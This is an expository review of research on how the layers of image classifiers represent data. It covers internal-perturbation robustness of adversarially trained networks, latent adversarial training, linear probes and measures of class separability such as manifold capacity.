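Cianfarani and colleagues also used CKA to compare different layers of the same network on clean images. In standard networks, similarity is high within blocks of neighbouring layers and low between blocks. In adversarially trained networks, the blocks almost disappear, and even distant layers give similar representations. The effect strengthened as they raised the training budget from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They describe the layers of robust networks as less specialised and suggest that resisting attacks uses up the network's capacity. If that were the whole reason, wider networks should recover the block pattern, but widening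 the network made the blocks only marginally clearer and made almost no difference at large budgets.

By CKA, a robust network changes its representation less from input to output than a standard one does, and its late layers are more similar to its early ones. This may not mean that its layers unfold the data less, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which images differ most, and a classifier may rely on directions with little spread. Cianfarani and colleagues cite evidence that removing components of a representation that matter for accuracy can leave the CKA score almost unchanged. Two layers with a score near 1 can therefore still differ in how well a linear function separates the classes.

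## Measuring how much a change inside the network moves the output

A perturbation that has reached layer i still has to pass through the rear part g_i before it can change the predicted class. To test the rear part on its own, researchers run a clean image up to layer i, add a perturbation δ to the representation there, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The rear part is robust for that image if

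$$g_i(h_i(x)+\delta)$$

gives the correct class for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_i. The internal budget ε_i is the largest change allowed in any one activation. Nobody can check every δ, so PGD searches for a harmful one, as it does in pixel space. The share of images that survive the search is the rear part's accuracy under attack. At i = 0 this is the usual test of the whole network. A second measure is the local Lipschitz value of g_i around h_i(x).

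### A gain of 0.1 followed by a gain of 10

A network can be robust to changes in its input but fragile to changes at an inner layer. Suppose the layers up to layer i shrink every change to a tenth of its size, and the layers after it magnify every change tenfold. The overall gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Suppose also that an attack can change the input by at most 0.03, and that the predicted class flips once the output moves by 0.1. The attack can move layer i by at most 0.003 and the output by at most 0.03, so it fails. But a change of 0.03 made directly at layer i moves the output by 0.3, which is enough to flip the class.

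How much this matters depends on the scale of the internal activations. Suppose a ReLU layer joins the two parts. Multiplying its activations by 10 and dividing by 10 in the next layer gives both parts a gain of 1 and leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the same internal change of 0.03 now moves the output by only 0.03. Using the pixel budget for internal changes would therefore make the original network look fragile and the rescaled one robust, although both compute the same function.

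The internal budget should therefore match the layer's scale. One choice is the largest change that the permitted input perturbations cause at that layer. This is 0.003 in the first version and 0.03 in the second, and both versions then pass. In a linear network with a single number at each layer, this choice always makes the rear part exactly as robust as the whole network.

The equality can fail with two neurons. Suppose a single pixel moves both neurons together, each by a tenth of the pixel's change, and the output is 10(z₁ − z₂). Changing the pixel then never moves the output. If the pixel may change by up to 1, the matching internal budget is 0.1 per neuron. That budget also lets z₁ rise by 0.1 while z₂ falls by 0.1, which moves the output by 2. The rear part of the network is fragile to this internal change even after rescaling, but no input can produce it.

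### Rear parts of adversarially trained networks

Kumari and colleagues ran this test on networks trained against PGD on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes merged into nine groups). They tied the internal budget to the change that input attacks cause at each layer:

$$\varepsilon_i \;\propto\; \operatorname{mean}_{x}\, \|h_i(x)-h_i(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\|_\infty .$$

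Here x^adv is the attacked version of test image x, and the maximum norm picks out the neuron that changes most.

The rear parts were less accurate under attack than the whole network. Their accuracy generally fell as i grew and then partly recovered in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues plot these curves for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report the same trend on all five datasets. They call the recovery peculiar, but it likely happens because little of the network remains at that point. Just before the class scores, the rear part is a single linear map, so an internal attack can narrow the gap between the scores for the correct class y and another class j by at most ε_i‖w_y − w_j‖₁, where w_y and w_j are the weights for the two classes. At earlier layers, an attack can also exploit the non-linear layers that follow.

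They also estimated Lipschitz values by adding random noise of size ε_i and averaging over the test set. The whole network had a lower value after adversarial training than after standard training, but the rear parts showed no such pattern. These estimates are weaker evidence than the accuracy curves, because random noise rarely points in the direction of greatest response. The values are also in raw units, so rescaling a layer changes them. It doesn't change the rear part's accuracy under attack, because the attack budget scales with the layer. A difference in values between two separately trained networks could therefore come from scale alone, in either direction.

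A low average sensitivity can also be misleading. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) measures k-volatility in language models, which is the change in loss relative to the distance between representations at layer k. On film reviews, almost all the models had low average volatility in their late layers, but volatility in those layers best predicted which models an attack would fool.

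### How the internal budget decides the verdict

If the internal budget covers every change that permitted input perturbations can produce, an internal attacker can match any input attack and try others too, so the rear part of the network cannot be more robust than the whole. Kumari and colleagues set their budget using an average over images, so it covers all the reachable changes for some images but not for others. This choice still biases the comparison towards the result they found.

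The constant of proportionality matters even more, because the formula doesn't specify it and its value can reverse the result. As the constant shrinks, the accuracy of every rear part approaches the accuracy on unaltered images, which is far above the whole network's accuracy under attack, and as the constant grows, it approaches zero. Calling a rear part "less robust than the whole" is therefore meaningless without a specified constant, and the shape of the curve over depth is more informative than its height.

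Even the shape depends on the choice of norm. Under the maximum norm, the change in the most affected neuron sets the budget, and every other neuron may change by as much. If that change is five times the root-mean-square change across neurons, the corners of the permitted box are five times as far from the clean representation, in Euclidean distance, as the attacked image's representation is. A layer where the attack concentrates on a few neurons therefore has a large budget and may look fragile for that reason.

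No input can reach most of the box, either. The early blocks of the wide ResNet used for CIFAR-10 have 163,840 activations (160 channels of 32 by 32), all computed from 3,072 pixel values, so the representations that images can produce lie on a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that real inputs cannot induce every internal state. They clip each activation to the range found in the current batch of clean data to keep their internal perturbations plausible.

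We could remove the problem by allowing only reachable changes, but the test would then just repeat the ordinary attack on the input. An internal test adds information only through changes that input attacks do not produce, and those changes may or may not matter for real inputs.

### Training against internal perturbations

One way to test whether fragility in the later layers matters is to make those layers more robust and see whether the whole network improves. If they were fragile only in directions that changes to the input cannot produce, this should not make the network more robust to input attacks. Kumari and colleagues took adversarially trained networks and fine-tuned them for one to five epochs (passes through the training data) on a mixture of two losses, one under attack at the input and one under attack at a chosen layer. They call this latent adversarial training. Two control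 networks had the same amount of fine-tuning, one with further input attacks only and one with Gaussian noise at the chosen layer in place of the internal attack.

| Dataset | Chosen layer | Input attacks only | Noise inside | Attacks inside | Clean accuracy: input attacks only, attacks inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% | 87.27%, 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% | 60.38%, 60.94% |
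| SVHN | 10 | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% | 91.88%, 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% | 91.83%, 89.86% |
| MNIST | 2 | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% | 98.40%, 98.38% |

The three middle columns give accuracy under PGD at the input, with 10 steps for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, 8 for Restricted ImageNet and 40 for MNIST. Training with internal attacks raised this accuracy by four to seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room for improvement. Given the controls, extra training time or noise in general is unlikely to explain the gain. On Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by two points.

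The table shows the best layer for each dataset, which favours the method. On CIFAR-10, however, choosing one of four layers at random at each step still gave 53.50%. Limiting the internal perturbation by its Euclidean length instead of its largest entry gave 53.46%, so the training result is much less sensitive to the choice of norm than the depth profile might be. As expected, the benefit grew as the chosen layer moved deeper and shrank again for the last layers, roughly where the rear parts had been weakest.

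PGD can overstate robustness, so the gain needs to be checked with stronger attacks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network of Kumari and colleagues scored 49.12%, down from the 53.04% they had reported with 100-step PGD. The original network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists the same architecture for both. Kumari and colleagues' network therefore led by 5.1 points under AutoAttack, compared with 6.9 in their own 100-step test. Most of the gain seems to hold, although they may have used a different copy of the original network as their control.

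The gain is modest compared with another model Croce and Hein tested, a ResNet-50 from a public library for adversarial training. That model has about half as many parameters and was trained without internal attacks, and it scored 49.25%. A different recipe for ordinary adversarial training can evidently improve robustness as much as the internal attacks did. The experiment supports the claim that some internal fragility affects robustness at the input, but does not show that this fragility is the main limit on robustness.

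Casper and colleagues later used internal training against failures that the training attacks did not cover. On ImageNet, they perturbed a ResNet-50 between its last residual block and the pooling layer, then tested it with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Training with internal attacks improved this score by 68% more than training with input attacks did. The advantage was only 1.1% on a text classifier perturbed at layer 3 of 24. They chose these layers after trying several. They found no clear difference between a plain norm and one adjusted for each neuron's typical range. Unreachable states are an advantage for their purpose because an unforeseen failure may pass through states that the known attacks never produce.

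Kumari and colleagues' control suggests that random noise inside the network is a weaker substitute for adversarial training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports more success, mostly in early layers, with noise shaped to follow the network's representations of the data. But a convolutional network with this noise reached only 57% under PGD attack, compared with 74% after adversarial training.

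### Fragility that inputs can reach

A more direct test is to look for image perturbations that exploit the weak directions inside the network. Kumari and colleagues tried this and gained little over PGD. Their attack lowered MNIST accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it came within 0.2 points of 10-step PGD. Either image perturbations cannot exploit most of the internal fragility, or the search failed to find the ones that can.

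In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu showed that image perturbations computed using intermediate features can defeat networks whose training had protected them well against PGD, because false features in one layer carry over into later layers. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18s from four kinds of adversarial training. LAFEAT left accuracy about one to four percentage points lower than PGD did. For the network trained with plain PGD, accuracy was 37.05% under LAFEAT and 38.75% under PGD. The LAFEAT perturbations stay within the pixel budget, so an attacker can exploit the fragility they reveal by changing the image, but that fragility is small.

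Jin and colleagues explain the extra damage by how representations cluster. For each layer, they compute the mean representation of every class in the training set and assign each test image to the class with the nearest mean. The share of correct assignments is the layer's clustering accuracy. In adversarially trained networks, clustering accuracy on clean images rose with depth until it roughly matched the network's own accuracy. The two also ended up close together under PGD, but not under LAFEAT. LAFEAT reduced clustering accuracy less than PGD did in all four blocks of the network, yet the final accuracy was lower. The average shift at the last convolutional layer was also smaller under LAFEAT than under PGD.

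So a smaller internal change did more harm, yet left more images nearest to the mean of their correct class. This can happen if the rear part of the network responds strongly to a direction in which the classes vary little. Jin and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training misses such changes because it searches only for inputs that raise the output loss. That is plausible, though the clustering measurements show more about what the training misses than about why it misses it.

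The remedy adds two things to training: a search for harmful inputs that cause only small internal shifts, and a penalty on the spread of each class around its mean. On ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.02% to 42.52% and under LAFEAT from 37.05% to 43.08%. On a wider ResNet, accuracy under LAFEAT rose from 41.71% to 43.75%, but accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, going from 44.24% to 44.10%. The remedy seems to help against LAFEAT, the attack it was built for, in both networks, but to bring a general benefit only in the smaller one. Tight clusters alone are not enough. RobustBench lists one defence that restricts the hidden representations and another that trains by clustering, with accuracies of 0.28% and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

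Weak directions also differ between depths. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attached linear classifiers to the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 and attacked them one at a time on CIFAR-10. Attacks that fooled the classifiers at early layers did not fool those at middle and late layers. The layers in between evidently removed much of the attacks' effect, so a representation can look badly corrupted at one depth with little effect on the output.

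### "Critical" layers

Since 2024 several papers have ranked layers by how "critical" they are, but they do not all measure the same thing. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, attack the input and define

$$W_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\|_2,\qquad C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}},$$

where N_i is the number of activations in layer i. The index C_i is the growth of the perturbation across one layer. It belongs with the front-part profiles and does not test what the rear part does with the change. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise scores a layer by how far its activations shift under a perturbed input.

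The rescaling objection applies to the index, which is also biased towards layers that reduce the number of neurons. Many layers of a ResNet-50 reduce it fourfold, which doubles the index if the typical change per neuron stays the same.

The ranking is nonetheless useful in practice. Gopal and colleagues first trained networks against PGD for 50 epochs, then fine-tuned only the layers with the highest index and selected them afresh every ten epochs. In ResNet-50 the five highest-ranked layers on CIFAR-10 were numbers 34, 41, 48, 3 and 36, and in ResNet-18 they were 11, 10, 4, 2 and 12. The rankings were similar on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 came out as follows:

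| Network | PGD training throughout | Fine-tuning critical layers | Fine-tuning random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 47.56% | 49.91% | 39.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.22% | 49.45% | 40.29% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.48% | 42.86% | 33.50% |

The random-layer control shows that the choice of layers matters. But keeping the initial critical layers fixed throughout training gave ResNet-50 a score of 46.08%, no better than ordinary adversarial training. The advantage came from updating the choice of layers as the weakness moved, which counts against the idea that the weakness stays in the same few layers.

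*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralised the effects of an attack on vision transformers layer by layer. Neutralising them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy. When neutralisation instead started at the last layer and extended backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until earlier layers were included. An attack can thus have its largest effect in late layers even though an early layer is the best place to stop it.

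Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, use "critical" in yet another sense. They reset one layer's weights to random values and measure the angle between the network's output probabilities before and after. Because the reset is a large change, it measures how much the network depends on what the layer has learned, not how sensitive g_i is near a clean representation. They tested fifty ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different methods. Adversarial training raised the average criticality, and larger attack budgets raised it further. The increase was mainly in the first two of the network's four stages, with a slight rise in the third and little change or a small drop in the fourth. The paper's abstract, however, contrasts adversarial training with methods that make early layers more important. The stage-by-stage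 results agree better with the retraining experiments of Bakiskan and colleagues, in which robustness also depended heavily on early layers. Individual values are uncertain because each is a mean of only three resets, and the standard error reached 45% for some layers.

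## Testing whether classes and other factors become linearly readable

A network can damp or amplify small changes at every layer without bringing its classes any closer to linear separability, so separability needs tests of its own. The usual one is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the trained network, records h_i(x) for a set of labelled inputs and fits a linear classifier to these vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, put the test in a general form. A feature y of the input is linearly represented at layer i if there are weights W and offsets b for which

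$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell\big(W h_i(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \tau,$$

where ℓ is a loss and τ is the error one is willing to tolerate. The feature may be the class, or something else such as the position of an object. The answer holds only for the stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Repeating the fit at every layer gives a curve of error against depth.

### When a probe succeeds too easily

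A probe may succeed only because the layer is wide. With N features, a hyperplane can split N + 1 points into any two groups, as long as the points have no special alignment. The early blocks of the wide ResNet used for CIFAR-10 have over three times as many activations as there are training images (50,000), so a probe there could probably fit random labels perfectly. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer* describes the effect more generally. In high dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate any one point from the rest, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

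Widening a layer can make classes more linearly separable only if the layer has a non-linearity, but even random weights can then help. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) links wider random layers to higher separability, and finds that another random layer is unlikely to help once separability is already high.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by scoring the probe on new images, running the same test on an untrained copy of the network, and taking the same number of features from every layer, for example by random projection. They should also probe the raw input. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* reports that raw MNIST digits are unexpectedly separable, which leaves the layers little to improve.

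Even when a probe succeeds in a fair test, it shows only that the information is present in linear form. Lee and colleagues point out that a probe cannot establish that the rest of the network uses this information. To establish that, researchers need to intervene by changing the representation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes to match.

### Spread, neighbours and capacity

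Once a probe's error reaches zero, it can't register further progress. Measures of how tightly each class clusters still can. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, compare the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$Q_i = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}.$$

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class mean, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. A small ratio means compact, well-spaced classes. *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022) uses a similar measure, the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺, where ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. This measure counts spread within a class only along directions in which the class means differ.

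The two measures give different results for the two circles lifted to heights 1 and 4. Q is high, at 2.5/2.25 or about 1.1, because each circle is wide, even though a plane separates them perfectly. He and Su's measure is zero because the class means differ only in height and neither circle varies in height.

The soft nearest-neighbour loss looks at neighbours instead of means. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, imagine picking a random neighbour for each point in a batch, with nearby points more likely. The loss is the average negative log probability that the neighbour has the same class:

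$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{k\neq j,\;y_k=y_j} e^{-\|z_j-z_k\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq j} e^{-\|z_j-z_k\|^2/T}},\qquad z_j=h_i(x_j).$$

The temperature T sets how far away a neighbour can be and still count. Frosst and colleagues use the lowest loss over all T as the score, which makes it independent of the layer's scale. A high score means the classes are entangled.

Low entanglement does not imply linear separability, because a class may consist of several pure clusters far apart. The two circles in the plane, before any layer has lifted them, also show this. With a hundred evenly spaced points on each circle, a point's nearest neighbours are on its own circle, at most 0.13 away, while the other circle is at least 1 away. The loss is therefore practically zero, though no line separates the classes. The loss also depends on the batch size, because with twelve aligned points per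 circle, an outer point's nearest neighbour is on the inner circle.

Manifold capacity comes closest to measuring linear separability while adjusting for layer width. Each of P class manifolds in a space of N features is randomly assigned, as a whole, to one of two groups. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can still separate the two groups for most such assignments. Because capacity depends on how few features are enough for this separation, a layer doesn't score higher just because it has more features.

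Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, estimate capacity from two properties of each manifold. The radius R_M is the typical size, relative to the distance of the manifold's centre from the origin, of the parts that constrain the separating plane. The dimension D_M is the effective number of directions in which those parts extend. Together they give a width w = R_M√D_M, and if the centres lie in random positions, then approximately

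$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \int_{-\infty}^{w} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(w-t)^2\,dt.$$

A class with a width of 0 is a single point, and the capacity is then 2 classes per feature. At widths of 1, 2 and 3, the capacity falls to about 0.52, 0.20 and 0.10, so a layer with 1,000 features could hold roughly 520, 200 or 100 separable classes. Classes are harder to separate when their centres point in similar directions, and Dapello and colleagues report the correlation between centres alongside the width.

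Capacity averages over random groupings of classes, most of which no classifier needs, so it can miss a single badly placed pair of classes. The estimate also depends on sample size, because with M points per manifold it cannot fall below 2/M, which is 0.04 for the 50 images per class that Dapello and colleagues used. Neither D_M nor R_M describes the whole manifold, so a fall in D_M is not the same as a fall in intrinsic dimension.

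### Standard networks

On most of these measures, standard networks behave as the hypothesis predicts. Wang and colleagues review experiments in which probes did better in deeper layers. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* measured manifold capacity in AlexNet and VGG-16, two convolutional networks for ImageNet, and found that training increases separability across the layers. Dapello and colleagues found that the capacity of class manifolds in a standard ResNet-50 rose with depth and was highest at the average pooling layer, just before the class scores.

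He and Su went further and proposed a quantitative law. In trained networks, their measure of spread falls by about the same factor at every layer:

$$D_i \approx \rho^{\,i} D_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

If each layer multiplied the measure by 0.5, eight layers would reduce it from 10 to 0.04, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The researchers illustrate the law with fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained with three different optimisers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They call the law simple and approximate, and claim it only for a class of modern vision architectures.

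Wang and colleagues give a partial explanation using deep linear networks, which have no non-linearity. The layers of such a network multiply to a single matrix, but the representation still changes from layer to layer. Suppose training has found weights with the smallest possible norm, divided evenly between layers, and each layer has only a few strong directions. These directions carry the differences between classes, and the layer shrinks everything else to order ε. Because Q measures squared spread, each layer multiplies it by a factor of order ε²/n^{1/L}, where n is the number of training examples per class and L is the number of layers, so Q decays geometrically with depth.

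They also track how distinct the class means μ are, using

$$1-\max_{k\neq k'} \frac{\langle \mu_k,\mu_{k'}\rangle}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_{k'}\|},$$

and show that it grows linearly with depth. The two rates come from a proof that assumes nearly perpendicular training inputs in a space with more dimensions than there are examples. Photographs do not satisfy this, though linear networks trained on real images with ordinary initialisation showed roughly the same decay.

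The assumption that inputs are perpendicular also limits the theory to explaining how layers compress classes that are already linearly separable. Perpendicular inputs are linearly separable before the first layer, and linear layers cannot make inseparable classes separable.

Most late layers may compress the data without making the classes more linearly separable. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, along with a hybrid whose last five layers were linear. In both, a probe classified the training images almost perfectly after the first few layers, and the later layers mainly reduced the number of directions the representations occupied. Width inflates probe accuracy most easily on training images, so it is hard to say exactly where the classes become separable. Still, the hybrid's linear layers had much the same effect as the non-linear ones they replaced.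 A steady fall in He and Su's measure therefore doesn't mean that every layer makes the classes more linearly separable.

### Separating too early

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) reports that when layers were trained one at a time to make classes linearly separable, separability rose at every layer but levelled off. In networks where each layer had a deeper auxiliary classifier, which requires less separation from the layer itself, separability rose more slowly at first but reached a higher level.

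Frosst and colleagues found something similar without any greedy training. In the last block of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, entanglement fell sharply at the start of training, then rose in every layer except the output layer, where it kept falling. They suggest that the lower layers were learning features that several classes share. When they rewarded entanglement in the hidden layers during training, accuracy on new images rose slightly, from an average of 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. An automatic search that could reward or penalise entanglement also ended up with a reward for it.

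These gains are small, and entanglement rises over training time, not over depth. Probes can still perform well despite this rise, because nearest neighbours depend mostly on the directions in which images vary most, while a probe can use a direction with little variance. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every layer should separate the classes as much as it can. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that excessive separation can cause overfitting, because features that generalise involve some entanglement.

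### Folding instead of flattening

A network can increase separability by folding the data, although people often take rising separability as a sign that manifolds are becoming flatter. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Four neurons and a linear step can therefore send each point (x, y) to (|x|, |y|), which folds the plane along both axes.

Two folds make the two circles linearly separable, as the lift into a third dimension did. The folds turn each circle into a quarter-circle. On the inner arc, |x| + |y| lies between 1 and 1.41, and on the outer one between 2 and 2.83, so the line |x| + |y| = 1.7 separates the classes. Q was infinite before the folds because the circles share a centre, and it improves to about 2.3.

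But the folds have not straightened anything, because each arc is as curved as the circle it came from. If a point goes round a circle in twelve equal steps, starting on an axis, its folded path turns by 30 degrees at eight of the points and reverses completely at the other four. Each arc lies closer to its own chords, but only because it is shorter, so some tests of flatness would show an improvement even though the curvature has not changed.

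Folding destroys information, as collapsing a class to a point does. After the fold, (x, y) and (−x, y) have the same representation, so no later layer can distinguish them.

We don't know how much trained networks rely on folding, because probes, spread ratios and capacity can't distinguish it from flattening. Linear layers can't fold a plane, yet they reproduced the late compression in experiments by Wang and colleagues. If folding matters for separability, it probably matters most in the early layers. Testing this requires measuring curvature and paths, and probing for factors that a fold would erase.

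### Classes in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training does not appear to stop the classes from becoming separable with depth. Dapello and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, using 50 images from each of 50 classes. In both networks, capacity rose towards the last layers and peaked at the same layer. The rise in clustering accuracy that Jin and colleagues found also suggests this, since sorting images by the nearest class mean is a linear classification.

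Across networks and attack strengths, capacity at the last layer rose and fell with the network's accuracy, so a lower capacity on clean images may only reflect the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes.

Dapello and colleagues attacked the images with 64 steps of PGD, at budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, and measured the class manifolds again. The manifolds grew wider and their centres became more correlated in both networks, but much less so in the adversarially trained one. These attacks were fairly weak, since even the larger budget was only a quarter of the one used in training.

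To see where in the network this happens, they took 100 images and made 50 versions of each, with perturbations of at most 8/255. The versions of each image form a small manifold, whose width grew from layer to layer in the standard network but stayed roughly stable in the adversarially trained one. Random perturbations of the same size gave similar results, which suggests that the adversarially trained network responds less to small changes in general, not only to adversarial ones.

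In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the non-robust networks, the radius of these single-image manifolds grew quickly in the early layers and their capacity fell. The manifolds' dimension and the correlation between their centres were similar in all the networks. Capacity here measures how well a linear function can tell versions of one image from versions of another, so it can fall while the classes stay separable.

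Networks can also be robust without stable single-image manifolds. Dapello and colleagues tested networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex and adds random noise. These networks resisted weak attacks even though their manifolds widened, apparently because the noise already spread each clean image over much the same region as the attacks did. The early damping also does not carry over to every task. In a word-recognition network with adversarial training, the representation showed invariance to attacked speech only at the final average pooling layer.

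### Closer relatives, looser classes

Adversarial training also changes which classes are near each other. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, replaced maximum pooling with averaging, and computed the single remaining matrix, which has one column of weights per class. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the columns for any two animals or any two vehicles pointed in nearly the same direction, while those for an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite directions. Standard networks showed no such clear grouping.

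Removing a network's non-linearities changes the function it computes, so the blocks could be an artefact of the removal. But Bai and colleagues also compared the class means of the features in the original networks, and related classes again lay closer together in the robust ones. They even found the blocks in a purely linear model trained against PGD, which has no layers that could unfold the data. That model classified only 29.2% of clean images correctly. The grouping therefore doesn't need depth, and it seems to come from the training objective.

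This complicates measures of separability. When cats move closer to dogs, the smallest distance between any two class means shrinks, even though animals and vehicles may have moved further apart. An average over all pairs of classes could hide both changes.

Images within a class also seem to stay more distinct in adversarially trained networks. Seguin and colleagues compared how networks ranked the ten classes for each image, and found that rankings for images of the same class varied more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. An image's nearest neighbours in an adversarially trained network's output space were alike in colour and shape, whereas in a standard network they mostly shared only the class.

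A distillation experiment, in which a student network learned to copy a teacher's scores on clean images, suggests that these relations between classes matter for robustness. A student of the robust network reached 30.4% accuracy under attack. When Seguin and colleagues kept only the top score for each image and shuffled the others, the student still reached 13.3%. They then corrected the teacher's mistakes, which affected about a fifth of the training images, by swapping the scores of the predicted and true classes. Accuracy on clean images rose from 77.6% to 92.1%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.1%. The mistakes had evidently carried information about which classes an image resembled.

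Their best-known result concerns the gap between the highest score and the next, which is smaller after adversarial training, with many values near zero. Because gaps depend on the scale of the scores, it is safer to compare images within one network than to compare networks. In the adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps were much more likely to withstand an attack, but in the standard network a large gap didn't reliably indicate that an image would.

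### Attacked images among clean ones

The soft nearest-neighbour loss can also show whether attacked images leave the region of clean ones. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* computed the loss at each layer with digit images labelled as attacked or clean, not by digit. The two groups were highly entangled in the early layers and separated only slightly in later ones, with PGD images separating earliest. An attack can succeed without moving an image's representation into the wrong class's region. Images from attacks that minimise the total or Euclidean size of the change often had more neighbours from the correct class than from the predicted one, even near the last hidden layer.

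All of these networks had standard training, and the paper lists adversarially trained networks as a next step. There seem to be no comparable layer-by-layer scores for adversarially trained networks.

The widest survey of robust networks so far covers only one layer and one easy dataset. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. They trained 45 of the networks adversarially, using three kinds of single-step attack, five attack budgets and three random seeds. They then compressed the last hidden layer's representations to three dimensions and measured how far an attack moved each image, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

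They report that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. The networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack used in their own training had the largest displacements on average over all three attacks. But that attack was a weak one. It moved only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget, whereas the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by that much. The standard network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to the sign method and only 5.5 to the weaker attack at the same nominal budget. When all the networks face the sign method at the highest budget, the disagreement over ranks disappears:

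| Training | Accuracy lost under attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Weaker attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Training on the weaker attack reduced the displacement by more than a quarter but the loss in accuracy by only a sixth. Across the 45 combinations of training method, budget and test attack, no adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the standard one. This agrees with the results on larger networks, but none of these measures shows whether the digit classes are linearly separable.

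### Factors other than class

There is less evidence for factors such as pose, size and position. Lee and colleagues describe a test by Reizinger and colleagues, who fitted linear decoders to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The decoders predicted human annotations of ImageNet photographs, such as an object's size or position, significantly better than chance. This shows that training a network to classify images leaves other factors partly readable near the output. It does not show whether those factors became more readable with depth, and a linear decoder fitted to the pixels might predict some of them too.

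Seguin and colleagues observed that neighbours in adversarially trained networks look similar, which hints that colour and shape survive better than after standard training. A linear probe for those factors would test this more directly.

Researchers have probed language models for dozens of features, so these models offer far more data on depth. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Interventions that shift the sentiment of the text by adding a vector to the representation follow the same pattern, and political perspective follows a similar one. For a set of traits including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, probes and interventions in a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15. Information about times and places levels off about halfway through the network.

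Lee and colleagues discuss proofs that explain why training to predict the next word should produce linear structure, but by construction these proofs apply only to the last layer. Experiments more often find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers, and several of the known non-linear representations are in the last layer. Lee and colleagues treat this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

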